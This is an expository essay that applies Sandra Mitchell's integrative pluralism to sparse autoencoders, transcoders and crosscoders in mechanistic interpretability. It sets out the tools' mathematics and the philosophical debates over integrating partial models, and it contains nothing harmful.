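# Integrative pluralism and the combination of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

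## Three ways of decomposing one network

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are tools from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Each describes part of the network's internal activity as a short list of active "features", many of which people can name. But they describe different parts, and a researcher who applies all three to one language model gets three descriptions that do not obviously fit together.

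The philosopher Sandra Mitchell developed integrative pluralism for biology, where several models of one complex system often coexist, each covering some causes and ignoring others. On her account, scientists need not reduce these partial models to a single theory, but they have to integrate them to explain a concrete case. For a language model, the concrete case is a behavior, meaning its output on a given prompt or a narrow family of prompts. No published work seems to apply Mitchell's view to the three interpretability tools by name, so the application here is a reconstruction from two separate literatures.

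### Inside a transformer

The network in question is nearly always a transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back on; no layer overwrites it. Researchers call this running vector, of which there is one at every token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalization:

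$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the layer's set of attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Much of interpretability depends on this sum because it lets researchers ask how much one component contributed.

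Attention heads move information between token positions. A head at position $t$ forms a query vector from its own residual stream and compares it with a key vector from each position it can look at, which in a language model means its own position and the earlier ones. The comparison gives weights that add up to one:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

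where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then gathers a third kind of vector, the value, from each position in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at position $t$. So the pattern settles where the head draws information from, and the values settle what it carries over.

An MLP has no access to other positions. It expands the vector at one position into a larger hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and projects the result back down:

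$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The entries of the hidden layer are the neurons. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because of this nonlinearity, the effect of a direction in the input on the output depends on which neurons the rest of the input has switched on, so it changes from one prompt to the next.

### From neurons to dictionaries

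Neurons would be a natural unit of analysis if each responded to one concept and influenced the model's output accordingly. A "blue" neuron, for example, would fire on the word "blue" and little else, and raising its activation would push the output towards blue things. Some neurons come close to this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found single neurons responding to French text. Switching off one such neuron in a 70-million-parameter model raised the model's prediction error by 8%. A neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model also detected French well, but switching it off raised the error by only 0.2%.

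Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how a model with more concepts than neurons has to "smear" each concept across many neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. These directions overlap slightly, but the overlaps rarely cause problems if few features are active at once.

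A toy case shows how this can work. Two features share a number line, one as positive values and the other as negative. If they are seldom active together, one ReLU can recover the positive feature and another the negative one, with errors that approach zero as the features become rarer. But Shi and colleagues note that a purely linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

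Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes also produces polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore good evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, but weaker evidence about how many features the network holds.

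If there are more features than dimensions, methods such as principal component analysis cannot find them all, because they return at most one direction per dimension. Finding them all requires an overcomplete dictionary, a learned set of directions that outnumber the dimensions and of which only a few are active on any input. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers were already learning such dictionaries from images and other signals in the 1990s. The interpretability tools apply the idea to a network's activations, the vectors it computes on its way to an output. Each element of a dictionary is a feature, and it has an activation (often zero) on each input. Shi and colleagues prefer to call the elements "latents", because it is an open question whether they match anything the network itself uses as a unit.

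### Sparse autoencoders

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher picks one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the output of one MLP, and records the activation $h$ there over a large body of text. The SAE then learns to rebuild $h$ from a few features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

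$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes how active each feature is, and $z$ lists those activations. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes activity in $z$ so that most features stay at zero. Researchers usually also fix each decoder column at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match, with no gain in sparsity. Newer designs replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that limits activity directly, for instance by keeping only the largest activations on each input.

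The dictionaries can be very large. One SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million are ever active. Both numbers depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so neither measures how many features the model has.

Barez and colleagues describe how an SAE feature that responds to tokens beginning with the letter S can fail to activate on the word "short" because a separate "short" feature includes part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are. They also report that retraining the same SAE from a different random seed often preserves fewer than half of its features, and they recommend treating any one dictionary as one of several valid approximate decompositions.

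An SAE represents a state, the activation at one place in the network. It doesn't represent how the network arrived at that state or what later layers do with it. One can train a second SAE at a later layer and study how the first SAE's features affect the second's. But if an MLP lies between them, those effects pass through many neurons and their nonlinearities, which brings back the difficulty of analyzing the raw network.

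### Transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this problem. Suppose an SAE feature after an MLP fires on some prompt, and an experiment on that prompt traces the firing to an earlier feature for Polish surnames. The experiment doesn't show whether an English surname would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature fires on other prompts without the later one, because it measured the MLP's behavior on only one input. Averaging over many inputs gives a general answer but obscures what mattered on the original prompt.

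Their remedy was to give the dictionary a different target. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A transcoder's formulas are nearly the same as an SAE's, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output rather than its own input. A feature's encoder vector therefore describes a pattern in the MLP's input, and its decoder vector describes what the MLP outputs when that pattern is present. The transcoder is a stand-in for the MLP, wider than the original but with few units active at once.

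The gain is that the connection between two features splits into two factors. For feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder and feature $j$ in a later one, at the same token position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i \,\left(w_{\text{dec},i}\cdot w_{\text{enc},j}\right)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the term in brackets is the same for every prompt. It measures how closely the direction that $i$ writes aligns with the direction that $j$ reads, and it can be computed from the trained weights without running the model. The term therefore supports a general statement about how $i$ and $j$ are connected, which the surname experiment could not.

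Dunefsky and colleagues also examined a feature from the first MLP of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They multiplied the feature's encoder vector by the model's table of token vectors, which gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on the feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature apparently fires on Polish and similar surnames, which the researchers could infer without reading any text that activated it.

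The bracketed term is a less certain guide to the real network, because it describes the transcoder and applies to the MLP only as far as the transcoder imitates it well. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has carried a bound on the approximation error through to these contributions. The evidence on transcoder quality is mixed. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input. In their tests on three models, transcoders were about as faithful as SAEs or better. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of one model. Uneven tuning, which both teams acknowledge as a possibility, may explain the disagreement.

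A transcoder also does not capture anything that bypasses its MLP. If the residual stream already carries a feature and the MLP does not act on it, that feature may not appear in the transcoder, even when it determines the model's answer ten layers later.

### Crosscoders

The residual stream does carry many features a long way. A separate SAE at each layer then learns the same feature over and over, with no indication that the copies belong together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers several layers at once. In its basic form it reads the activations $h^\ell$ of all the covered layers into one shared set of features and rebuilds every layer from that set:

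$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \sum_{\ell}\|h^{\ell}-\hat{h}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

A feature $i$ has one activation $z_i$ for the whole stack but a separate decoder vector $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ at each layer. The penalty adds up the lengths of those vectors, so it grows as the feature writes to more layers. This pushes training toward shrinking the feature's vectors at layers where they don't improve the reconstruction.

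A crosscoder feature counts as a single feature because its activation is shared across layers. Its direction can change from layer to layer, and Lindsey and colleagues found that most directions drift considerably with depth, even across layers where the feature stays strong. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues instead kept each feature's direction fixed by training one ordinary SAE on the residual stream of every layer together. They expected its features to switch on at some layer and stay on, but found that a feature was often active at just one layer for a given token. Drifting directions would produce that result.

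Researchers vary the basic design according to which layers a feature may read and which it must reconstruct:

- In an acausal crosscoder, features read from all the covered layers and write to all of them. The reconstruction of layer 3 can therefore use information from layer 12, which the network itself could never do.
- In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones.
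- In a strictly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and predicts only what the network computes after that point. The cross-layer transcoder on which Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs of model computation is of this type.

The three tools thus overlap. Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder. A crosscoder that covers a single layer is an SAE, and one that reads an MLP's input and predicts only its output is a transcoder. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) likewise presents causal crosscoders as generalized transcoders. Below, "crosscoder" alone means the acausal kind, which describes a state but not what caused it.

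Lindsey and colleagues trained a mixed design, a crosscoder that read only the residual stream before an MLP but had to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Some of its features belonged to the input, some to the output, and some to both. One output-only feature responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". The features that feed it each respond to one such word in particular contexts. The MLP seems to group these specific words into a more abstract category.

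The second use of crosscoders is to compare different models instead of different layers. The equations stay the same, but $\ell$ now indexes models, and the learned dictionary contains some features shared by both models and others specific to one. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to successive snapshots of one model during training.

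A crosscoder is meant to capture states that several layers share, but how often the standard version does so is in dispute. On an 18-layer model, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which suggests that separate SAEs duplicate many features across layers. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the activation of a standard crosscoder feature effectively depends on only one or two layers on average, even though its decoder vectors spread evenly over all of them. The decoder vectors show where a feature helps with reconstruction, not which layers make it fire. In the same paper, features that do depend on several layers tend to detect concepts, such as US states and cities, while the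 more common single-layer features tend to detect surface patterns, such as digits.

### One small computation under each tool

A hypothetical case from Lindsey and colleagues helps distinguish the objects. Two features, 1 and 2, are present in the residual stream from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third feature, which is active only when both of the others are. All three are still present at layer $L+4$.

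Five SAEs, one at each layer, find 13 features in total: feature 1 five times, feature 2 five times and feature 3 three times. Each entry is correct for its own layer, but the dictionaries don't show which entries are copies of the same feature, or that features 1 and 2 gave rise to feature 3.

A transcoder on the MLP at layer $L+2$ can show that. Ideally, it contains a feature whose encoder vector aligns with both features 1 and 2, whose threshold neither can cross alone, and whose decoder vector writes the direction of feature 3. It does not show that features 1 and 2 also continue unchanged to layer $L+4$, because the MLP is not involved in carrying them there. It also covers only half of the computation, since the MLP at layer $L+3$ contributes too and needs its own transcoder.

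An ideal crosscoder lists three features and shows at which layers each is present. This is by far the shortest description, but the acausal version omits the "and", so it doesn't explain why feature 3 appears at layer $L+2$. A causal version can add arrows between the features, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that its causal account probably differs from what the network does. It shows a feature that persists through ten layers as a single jump from the first to the last. Lindsey and colleagues see each step, from neurons to SAE or transcoder features and then to crosscoders, as moving further from the literal network in exchange for simplicity.

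The example is also simplified in that everything happens at one token position. In most real behaviors, attention heads bring in information from other positions. An SAE can decompose a head's output, and one can trace a transcoder's features back through a head, but only by taking the attention pattern as given. None of the three methods explains why the head attended where it did.

| Tool | What it represents | What it leaves out |
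|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The state at one place, as a few active directions | What produced the state; what later layers do with it; whether the same feature exists elsewhere; attention patterns |
| Per-layer transcoder | The map from one MLP's input to its output | Whatever the residual stream carries past that MLP; the work of other MLPs; attention patterns |
| Crosscoder (acausal) | A state shared across several layers or models | How one feature gives rise to another; the direction of influence between layers; attention patterns |

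## What integrative pluralism claims

In *Why integrative pluralism?*, an essay adapted in 2004 from her book on biological complexity, Mitchell uses division of labor in social insects to develop her view. In a honeybee colony, some workers tend the young while others forage, and no bee assigns the tasks.

### Models that leave out other causes

A worker insect's task depends on her age, what she has learned, her genes, her internal state and her surroundings. Biologists model these influences separately. A model of natural selection shows how dividing labor makes a colony more efficient and so more successful at reproducing. A model of self-organization shows how the division could arise without central direction. Plutynski's review of Mitchell's *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* describes a simulation by Mitchell and Robert Page in which each insect responds once a stimulus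 passes a threshold. Simple feedback among the insects is enough to produce a stable division of roles. If workers with different genes also have different thresholds, the same stimulus sets one to work and leaves another idle.

Each of these models describes what would happen if nothing else interfered, a proviso philosophers call a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. The threshold model, for instance, leaves out hormones, so it cannot contradict a model of what hormones do. Mitchell concludes that models of different causes need not conflict and that a biologist can accept all of them.

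Compatible models can lead to conflicting explanations when biologists apply them to an actual colony, where many causes operate together and alter one another's effects. Suppose a worker bee starts to forage unusually early in life. One biologist attributes this entirely to her genes, and another entirely to a shortage of food in the hive. Deciding between these explanations requires what Mitchell calls integration, which means establishing which causes were at work in this colony, how strong each was and how they affected one another.

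Ants divide their labor too, and a worker's age, learning and circumstances again make a difference. But ant colonies usually have much less genetic diversity than bee colonies, so a model that depends on genetic differences among workers often does not apply to them. However, Boomsma and colleagues, whose 1999 study Mitchell cites, found nearly as much diversity in one species of ant as in honeybees. Division of labor therefore has no single explanation, and biologists have to work out which causes matter in each species.

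Yet Mitchell writes that honeybees and leaf-cutting ants each have only one "true" integrated explanation (the quotation marks are hers). She infers that explanations of the same case compete, even though the models behind them do not. The insects are better evidence against a general theory of division of labor than for the claim that each species has one true explanation, because the essay never spells out either explanation.

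Dietrich and Mitchell (2006), in *Integration without unification*, make a similar argument from the history of evolutionary theory. Shaw (2016) summarizes their argument in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*. Panselectionists held that natural selection was the most important mechanism of evolution and that only adaptive explanations were legitimate. That view failed when biologists found that random drift, the chance rise and fall of gene variants, plays a large part in molecular evolution, while selection predominates in the evolution of bodily form. The two levels called for different kinds of explanation. But Dietrich and Mitchell deny that biologists can study either level in isolation, and they hold that "in any given case only one answer will map onto the actual processes".

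### Reduction, "anything goes" and isolation

Mitchell places her view between reduction to a single basic science and tolerance of every theory scientists propose. She calls the argument for reduction compelling, which starts from the premise that there is one world and everything in it consists of matter. If scientific descriptions mirror that world, then a description of the smallest parts and the rules for how they combine should yield all the others. Biology would follow from chemistry, and chemistry from physics.

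Reductionists can strengthen this with causal completeness, the premise that events at the physical level are enough to cause everything that happens. Mitchell discusses an example from the philosopher John Dupré, in which someone types the letter "b" and an electron in the typing finger moves. If earlier microscopic events were enough to move the electron, the typist's intention seems to play no part in causing the movement.

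Mitchell grants that every physical event may have a complete physical cause, but she denies that any single theory represents that complete cause. Theories in physics, like those in every other science, are idealized and partial, and they omit local circumstances that helped cause the event. In *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, Mitchell (2023) distinguishes physicalism, which she accepts, from "physics-ism", her term for the assumption that descriptions in physics could replace all others.

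Her example there is protein folding. Physical models treat the water around the protein as uniform. Chemical models represent the water more realistically, because its attraction to only some parts of the protein affects the folding, but they omit the cell's other molecules. Biological models include those molecules, such as the chaperones that interact with proteins as they fold. Nobody can translate one of these models into another without loss, because each contains something the others lack.

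This is a good argument against deriving today's biological models from today's physical ones. A reductionist could still claim that a complete physical description would suffice in principle. Mitchell answers that such a description would amount to a duplicate of the system, which scientists would understand no better than the original. Plutynski also objects that Mitchell attributes to reductionists a belief in simple derivations that perhaps nobody held. She points out that even the philosophers most sympathetic to reduction expected to need complex principles to connect the levels.

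Mitchell associates the opposite extreme with Paul Feyerabend, who argued that science has no foundational standards of justification and that any form of argument is therefore acceptable. She finds keeping every theory, including inconsistent ones, as unacceptable as forcing them all into one. She accepts models of different causes, but not rival explanations of the same case.

She spends more effort on a position that looks much like her own. The biologist Paul Sherman divided questions about behavior into four levels. For division of labor in insects, biologists might ask why it evolved when it did, what it now contributes to the colony's fitness, how it develops over an insect's life, or which hormones or environmental cues trigger it. Sherman held that hypotheses compete only within a level. On one reading, this means biologists working at different levels can ignore one another.

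Mitchell calls this isolationism and objects that the processes interact. A population's genetics limits the variation that selection can act on, and selection in turn changes the population's genetics. A biologist who studies only one will get even that one wrong. The objection applies more to the isolationist reading than to Sherman's own claim, since answers that don't compete can still depend on each other.

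### Three types of integration

Mitchell distinguishes three types of integration, which she offers as working hypotheses from her studies of interdisciplinary research. She does not expect any one method to work everywhere.

The simplest kind of integration uses mechanical rules, which compute a joint effect from separate effects. If gravity and an electromagnetic force act on the same body, a physicist adds the two vectors to find how it will move. The geneticist Sewall Wright attempted something comparable for the effects of mutation and selection on gene frequencies. Such rules suit causes that are additive, act on the same things and operate over comparable periods. Mitchell's contrasting example is the slime mold, which forms a stalk that can't be explained by adding up what its cells do separately. While food lasts, the slime mold lives as separate amoebae that eat bacteria and divide.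 When food becomes scarce, a chemical signal stops the division and tens of thousands of cells gather into one body, which grows the stalk and releases spores.

Local theoretical unification puts several features of a process into one model of limited scope. Ecologists had evidence for two accounts of what regulates a food web, one based on predation and the other on the supply of resources. In 1997, Leibold and colleagues proposed a model that includes both forces. They left open whether it describes a single subsystem of a larger food web or the roughly additive behavior of many subsystems. Mitchell notes that if the subsystems add up, the model works rather like a mechanical rule, so her types of integration are not sharply distinct.

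Explanatory, concrete integration, as she calls it, is for cases too complicated for even a modest unified theory. Her example is a project that modeled Lake Erie to find out how its fish would respond to invading zebra mussels, falling phosphorus, continuing toxic contamination and fishing, all at once. The model covers six chemical quantities, five groups of phytoplankton, nine of zooplankton, zebra mussels and four other groups of bottom-dwelling animals, and seventeen groups of fish. It also represents how sunlight varies with season and place.

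This last detail matters because the organisms respond to light, temperature and nutrients in nonlinear ways. An alga's growth in average light differs from its average growth across bright and dim water, so a model that used averages for the whole basin would give wrong results. Some of the project's methods may work for other lakes, but Mitchell thinks they are unlikely to amount to a general procedure.

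### When models simply add up

In her 2023 essay, Mitchell changes her terms and contrasts integrating models with merely combining them. When one model leaves out features that another includes, combining the two might be enough if those features are causally independent, divide into distinct sub-features, or nest as parts within a whole. Maps illustrate the last two conditions. A map of the north of a town joins a map of the south at the boundary, and a street plan fits inside one square of a national map. If none of the conditions holds, scientists have to integrate the models.

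Causal independence is harder to recognize. Mitchell gives no formula, but for two causes with a measurable effect, additivity is a common test. Let $y_0$ be the outcome with neither cause present, $y_A$ and $y_B$ the outcomes with only one of them, and $y_{AB}$ the outcome with both. The effects are additive if

$$y_{AB} - y_0 = (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0)$$

Suppose either of two genes can keep an enzyme at 10 units, and the level falls to zero only if both are missing. Each gene adds 10 units when the other is missing, so their separate effects sum to 20, but the two together add only 10. A biologist who silences one gene at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither gene matters.

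Something like this happens in knockout experiments, in which biologists silence one gene and attribute any resulting change in the organism to its absence. Mitchell reports that in roughly 30% of such experiments with viable mutants, little or nothing changes. Some biologists, including Mario Capecchi, who invented the technique, suspected that the experiments had gone wrong. Others concluded that the silenced gene did not cause the trait. Ralph Greenspan proposed that the remaining genes reorganize into a different network that produces the same trait. This goes further than the enzyme example, where the second gene was a ready-made backup. If Greenspan is right, silencing a gene changes how the others work, and a gene may contribute differently in the altered organism than in the intact one.

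The independence condition also fails for honeybees. Social conditions in the colony can change which genes individual bees express. A biologist cannot calculate the effect of the genes and then add the effect of the colony, because the colony partly determines what the genes do.

Mitchell counted vector addition as a type of integration in her earlier essay, but under the 2023 terms it is combination. The narrower usage is better because it reserves "integration" for dealing with interactions between what one model includes and what another leaves out.

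### Whether an integration can fail

The 2023 conditions help identify cases that call for integration, but they give no criterion for judging whether it has succeeded. Mitchell insists that there is no algorithm for integration and that it will be "piecemeal and local". This raises the worry that any explanation that mentions two models could pass as integrated.

Her examples constrain what counts as integration more than her definitions do. A Lake Erie model built on basin-wide averages would be a failed integration with an identifiable mistake. In joint refinement, scientists correct two methods' results against each other, and they may find that the results are incompatible. Brigandt (2010), in *Beyond reduction and pluralism*, offers a more general standard. He regards integration as something scientists usually need to solve a particular problem, not as an aim in itself. To solve it,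 they may relate a few concepts, methods or explanations from different fields without merging the fields. By this standard, an integration fails if it leaves the problem unsolved.

This makes the term definite enough to use in a single case, if someone has first stated the problem. As a thesis about science in general, integrative pluralism remains hard to refute. Mitchell expects integration to take many forms, so almost any way of relating two models could count as integration.

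Plutynski makes the related point that one can support local unifications without believing that all science will unite, and she asks what integrative pluralism is "other than a very cautious endorsement of explanatory or theoretical unification". The objection seems right for local theoretical unification, since Mitchell herself likens this type to the explanatory unification that Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher defend. The Lake Erie project is different. Kitcher holds that science progresses by explaining more phenomena with fewer patterns of explanation, but the Lake Erie modelers used a great many factors to model a single lake, and their result may not apply to a neighboring lake.

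Mitchell also has some evidence that unification can hide differences between cases. Biologists distinguish selection for producing more offspring (fecundity) from selection for offspring that survive better, and both fall under the general idea of natural selection. She cites a review in which fecundity and survival were negatively related in seven of 22 laboratory studies and positively related in five. Among 41 field studies, the relation was negative in 23 and positive in four. The remaining studies found no significant relation. A model with one general term for selection would leave out these differences. Mitchell does not deny that Darwin's general idea can still be true of all these cases, but she asks anyone who prefers the more unified account to say what it is better for.

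Plutynski finds a further tension in the book. Mitchell warns against simple models of a complex world, but she also holds that every useful representation is partial, and her own simulation of insect roles is highly idealized. This leaves it unclear when a model is too simple. Mitchell later answered that a representation needs to capture only the causal features relevant to what scientists want to understand or do. That is reasonable, but it makes the adequacy of an explanation depend on a judgment of relevance, about which scientists may disagree.

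### One true explanation and many perspectives

Although Mitchell is a pluralist, she believes that each case has one true explanation. An objection that the philosopher Adrian Cussins raised in 1992 helps to explain why. As Shaw reports it, Cussins argued that a pluralist who accepts incompatible explanations of one world must either accept contradictions or treat the levels of explanation as independent of one another. But chairs consist of molecules and people consist of cells, so what happens at one level has consequences at the others. Mitchell avoids this objection by rejecting the independence of the levels. Her many models don't contradict one another because they describe different causes, and she allows only one correct account of how those causes produced a given event.

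Mitchell's later work makes the word "true" harder to interpret, because in the 2023 essay she denies that any physical object has a unique and complete description. An evening primrose looks plain yellow to people, but bees see ultraviolet patterns on it, and she considers both representations of its color correct. If the same holds for explanations, a single honeybee colony could have several correct integrated accounts, each suited to a different purpose.

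The two positions are compatible on a modest reading. The colony has one actual set of causes, and two contradictory answers to the same question about it cannot both be right. Different questions can still require different integrated explanations. On this reading, the competition Mitchell describes does occur, but only between explanations that address the same question.

Van der Merwe (2023), in *How pluralistic is pluralism really?*, proposes that scientists adopt pluralism as a short-term strategy for reaching unitary long-term goals. He thinks integrative pluralism tacitly aims at one such goal, objectual understanding, which is a grasp of a whole subject matter rather than single facts about it. Mitchell does want a more complete understanding than any one model provides, but the ants give her a reason to keep the separate models even after biologists have explained the honeybees.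 The next species may have a different mix of causes, and even a complete explanation of honeybees would be a poor starting point for explaining a colony whose workers are nearly identical genetically.

### Cases against integration

Deulofeu and Suárez have used Mitchell's view in their own research. In *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration?* (2023), they try to establish its limits, and argue that integration is sometimes undesirable and sometimes impossible.

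One case comes from Melinda Fagan's study of stem cell research. Most researchers in the field do experiments to find the molecules and interactions that allow stem cells to renew themselves and to turn into specialized cells, and they hope to use this knowledge for human health. A minority builds mathematical networks whose nodes represent genes and their products. These modelers study how such a network changes over time to derive general conditions under which a cell renews itself, specializes, or irreversibly loses its ability to become many other types.

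The experimenters complain that these networks lack molecular detail and correspond to no real genetic network, while the modelers object that the experimenters have found no general principles. Deulofeu and Suárez conclude that nobody can integrate the two approaches unless one community gives up its standard for a good explanation. This conclusion is more about the communities than the cells, whereas Mitchell's claim is about what it takes to explain a concrete case. Two groups may reject each other's standards while a third uses the results of both.

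Their other main case is stronger. Robert Batterman and Sara Green examined models of bone fracture at several scales. At an intermediate scale, bone has a stiff outer part made of tiny concentric cylinders and a spongy inner part made of a network of struts. Models at this scale can distinguish the bones of young people from those of elderly people or people with osteoporosis, because the structure of the network affects how easily a bone breaks. At the nanometer scale, bone consists of sheets of crystals, collagen and water, and the models give the same material density for everyone, so they don't help predict who will suffer a fracture. Models at different scales may also rest on incompatible assumptions. Deulofeu and Suárez argue that adding the smallest scale would make the explanation worse, because an explanation should not include irrelevant information.

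Mitchell can reply, as they anticipate, that scientists should integrate only what their question requires. She has made the same point about malaria. Draining swamps to remove the mosquitoes may reduce the disease, and doing so requires no knowledge of sickle-cell genetics. The nanoscale model is likewise irrelevant to the question of which bones break. If two relevant models made conflicting predictions, scientists could try joint refinement.

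Deulofeu and Suárez accept that this reply is not incorrect, but they think it exposes an assumption that the researchers involved share the same aims and standards. The reply also weakens the general thesis from "complex cases require integration" to "integrate when the question requires it". This weaker thesis would be nearly empty if scientists could recognize the need for integration only afterwards. The 2023 conditions help because scientists can investigate in advance whether the causes that matter to their question interact. Some questions do seem to require several scales. Deulofeu and Suárez mention research on the heart's electrical activity, in which scientists claim that they can validate a model only by considering everything from ions to the whole organ together. Deulofeu and Suárez leave open whether that claim is right.

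A defender could also reply that the levels are connected in the world itself, whatever scientists choose to study. The nodes in a stem cell model have to represent genes, or the same mathematics might describe almost anything. Deulofeu and Suárez think this argument fits Mitchell's view of complexity, although to their knowledge she has not developed it explicitly.

They answer that in some systems with a network structure, causation runs only downward. The organization of the whole constrains the parts, while the parts compose the whole without causing any of its behavior. If so, the lower level has no causal information to contribute, and integration across levels is impossible. They support this mainly by noting that the same mathematical structures describe ecosystems, tornadoes and the World Wide Web, regardless of what the parts are. They concede that the proposal is still schematic.

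The inference from these shared structures is doubtful. A model that represents species or web pages only as nodes will fit very different systems because it omits what distinguishes their parts. Mitchell holds that every model is partial in this way, and the omission is not evidence that the parts have no effects. To explain why the fish in a particular lake died out, an ecologist will probably still need to know which species they ate.

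## What integration requires for one behavior

Mitchell applies the idea of a partial model to two situations. Models of a honeybee colony describe different causes, such as the workers' genes and the food supply, that each contribute to the outcome. Models of a protein can differ because they come from different instruments, even though they describe the same structure.

X-ray crystallography records how the electron clouds around a crystallized protein's atoms scatter X-rays, from which researchers infer the atoms' relative positions. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records how atomic nuclei respond to a varying magnetic field, which lets researchers infer the distances between atoms. Mitchell cites a comparison of the two methods on 109 nearly identical proteins, which found the structures "on average, surprisingly dissimilar". In her view, both methods may correctly represent the features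 they detect, although she grants that some disagreements come from unreliable experiments or mistaken theory.

The difference matters when someone combines the models, because the effects of separate causes can add up, but measurements of the same thing can't. For example, two heaters in a tank may warm the water by roughly the sum of what each would do alone, but adding the readings of two thermometers in the tank doesn't give the water's temperature.

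### Dictionaries as causes and as instruments

Transcoders on the MLPs of different layers resemble models of different causes. Each MLP adds its own output to the residual stream, and a transcoder on one MLP leaves out what the others add. An SAE and an acausal crosscoder trained on the same residual stream are more like two instruments measuring the same thing. Both decompose an existing vector, possibly into different features.

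An SAE paired with a transcoder is harder to classify. Suppose the transcoder replaces the MLP in layer 5 and the SAE decomposes the residual stream just after that layer. The transcoder's features describe one contribution to the stream, while the SAE's features describe the total, which already includes that contribution. Both descriptions can be correct, and an analysis may need both, but adding them would count the MLP's contribution twice, like adding a deposit to a bank balance that already includes it.

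So dictionaries can be partial models in either of Mitchell's senses, and sometimes in a mixture of the two. An SAE is partial even when it reconstructs an activation perfectly, because the activation contains no record of how the network produced it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who use an SAE commit themselves to assumptions about the network. These researchers assume that features are sparse and that each corresponds to a direction. With some designs, including those that keep only the largest activations, they also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If that is false for some behavior, the SAE will drop something that mattered. These assumptions make using an SAE different from a mere change of notation, such as converting miles to kilometers, which would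 leave nothing to integrate.

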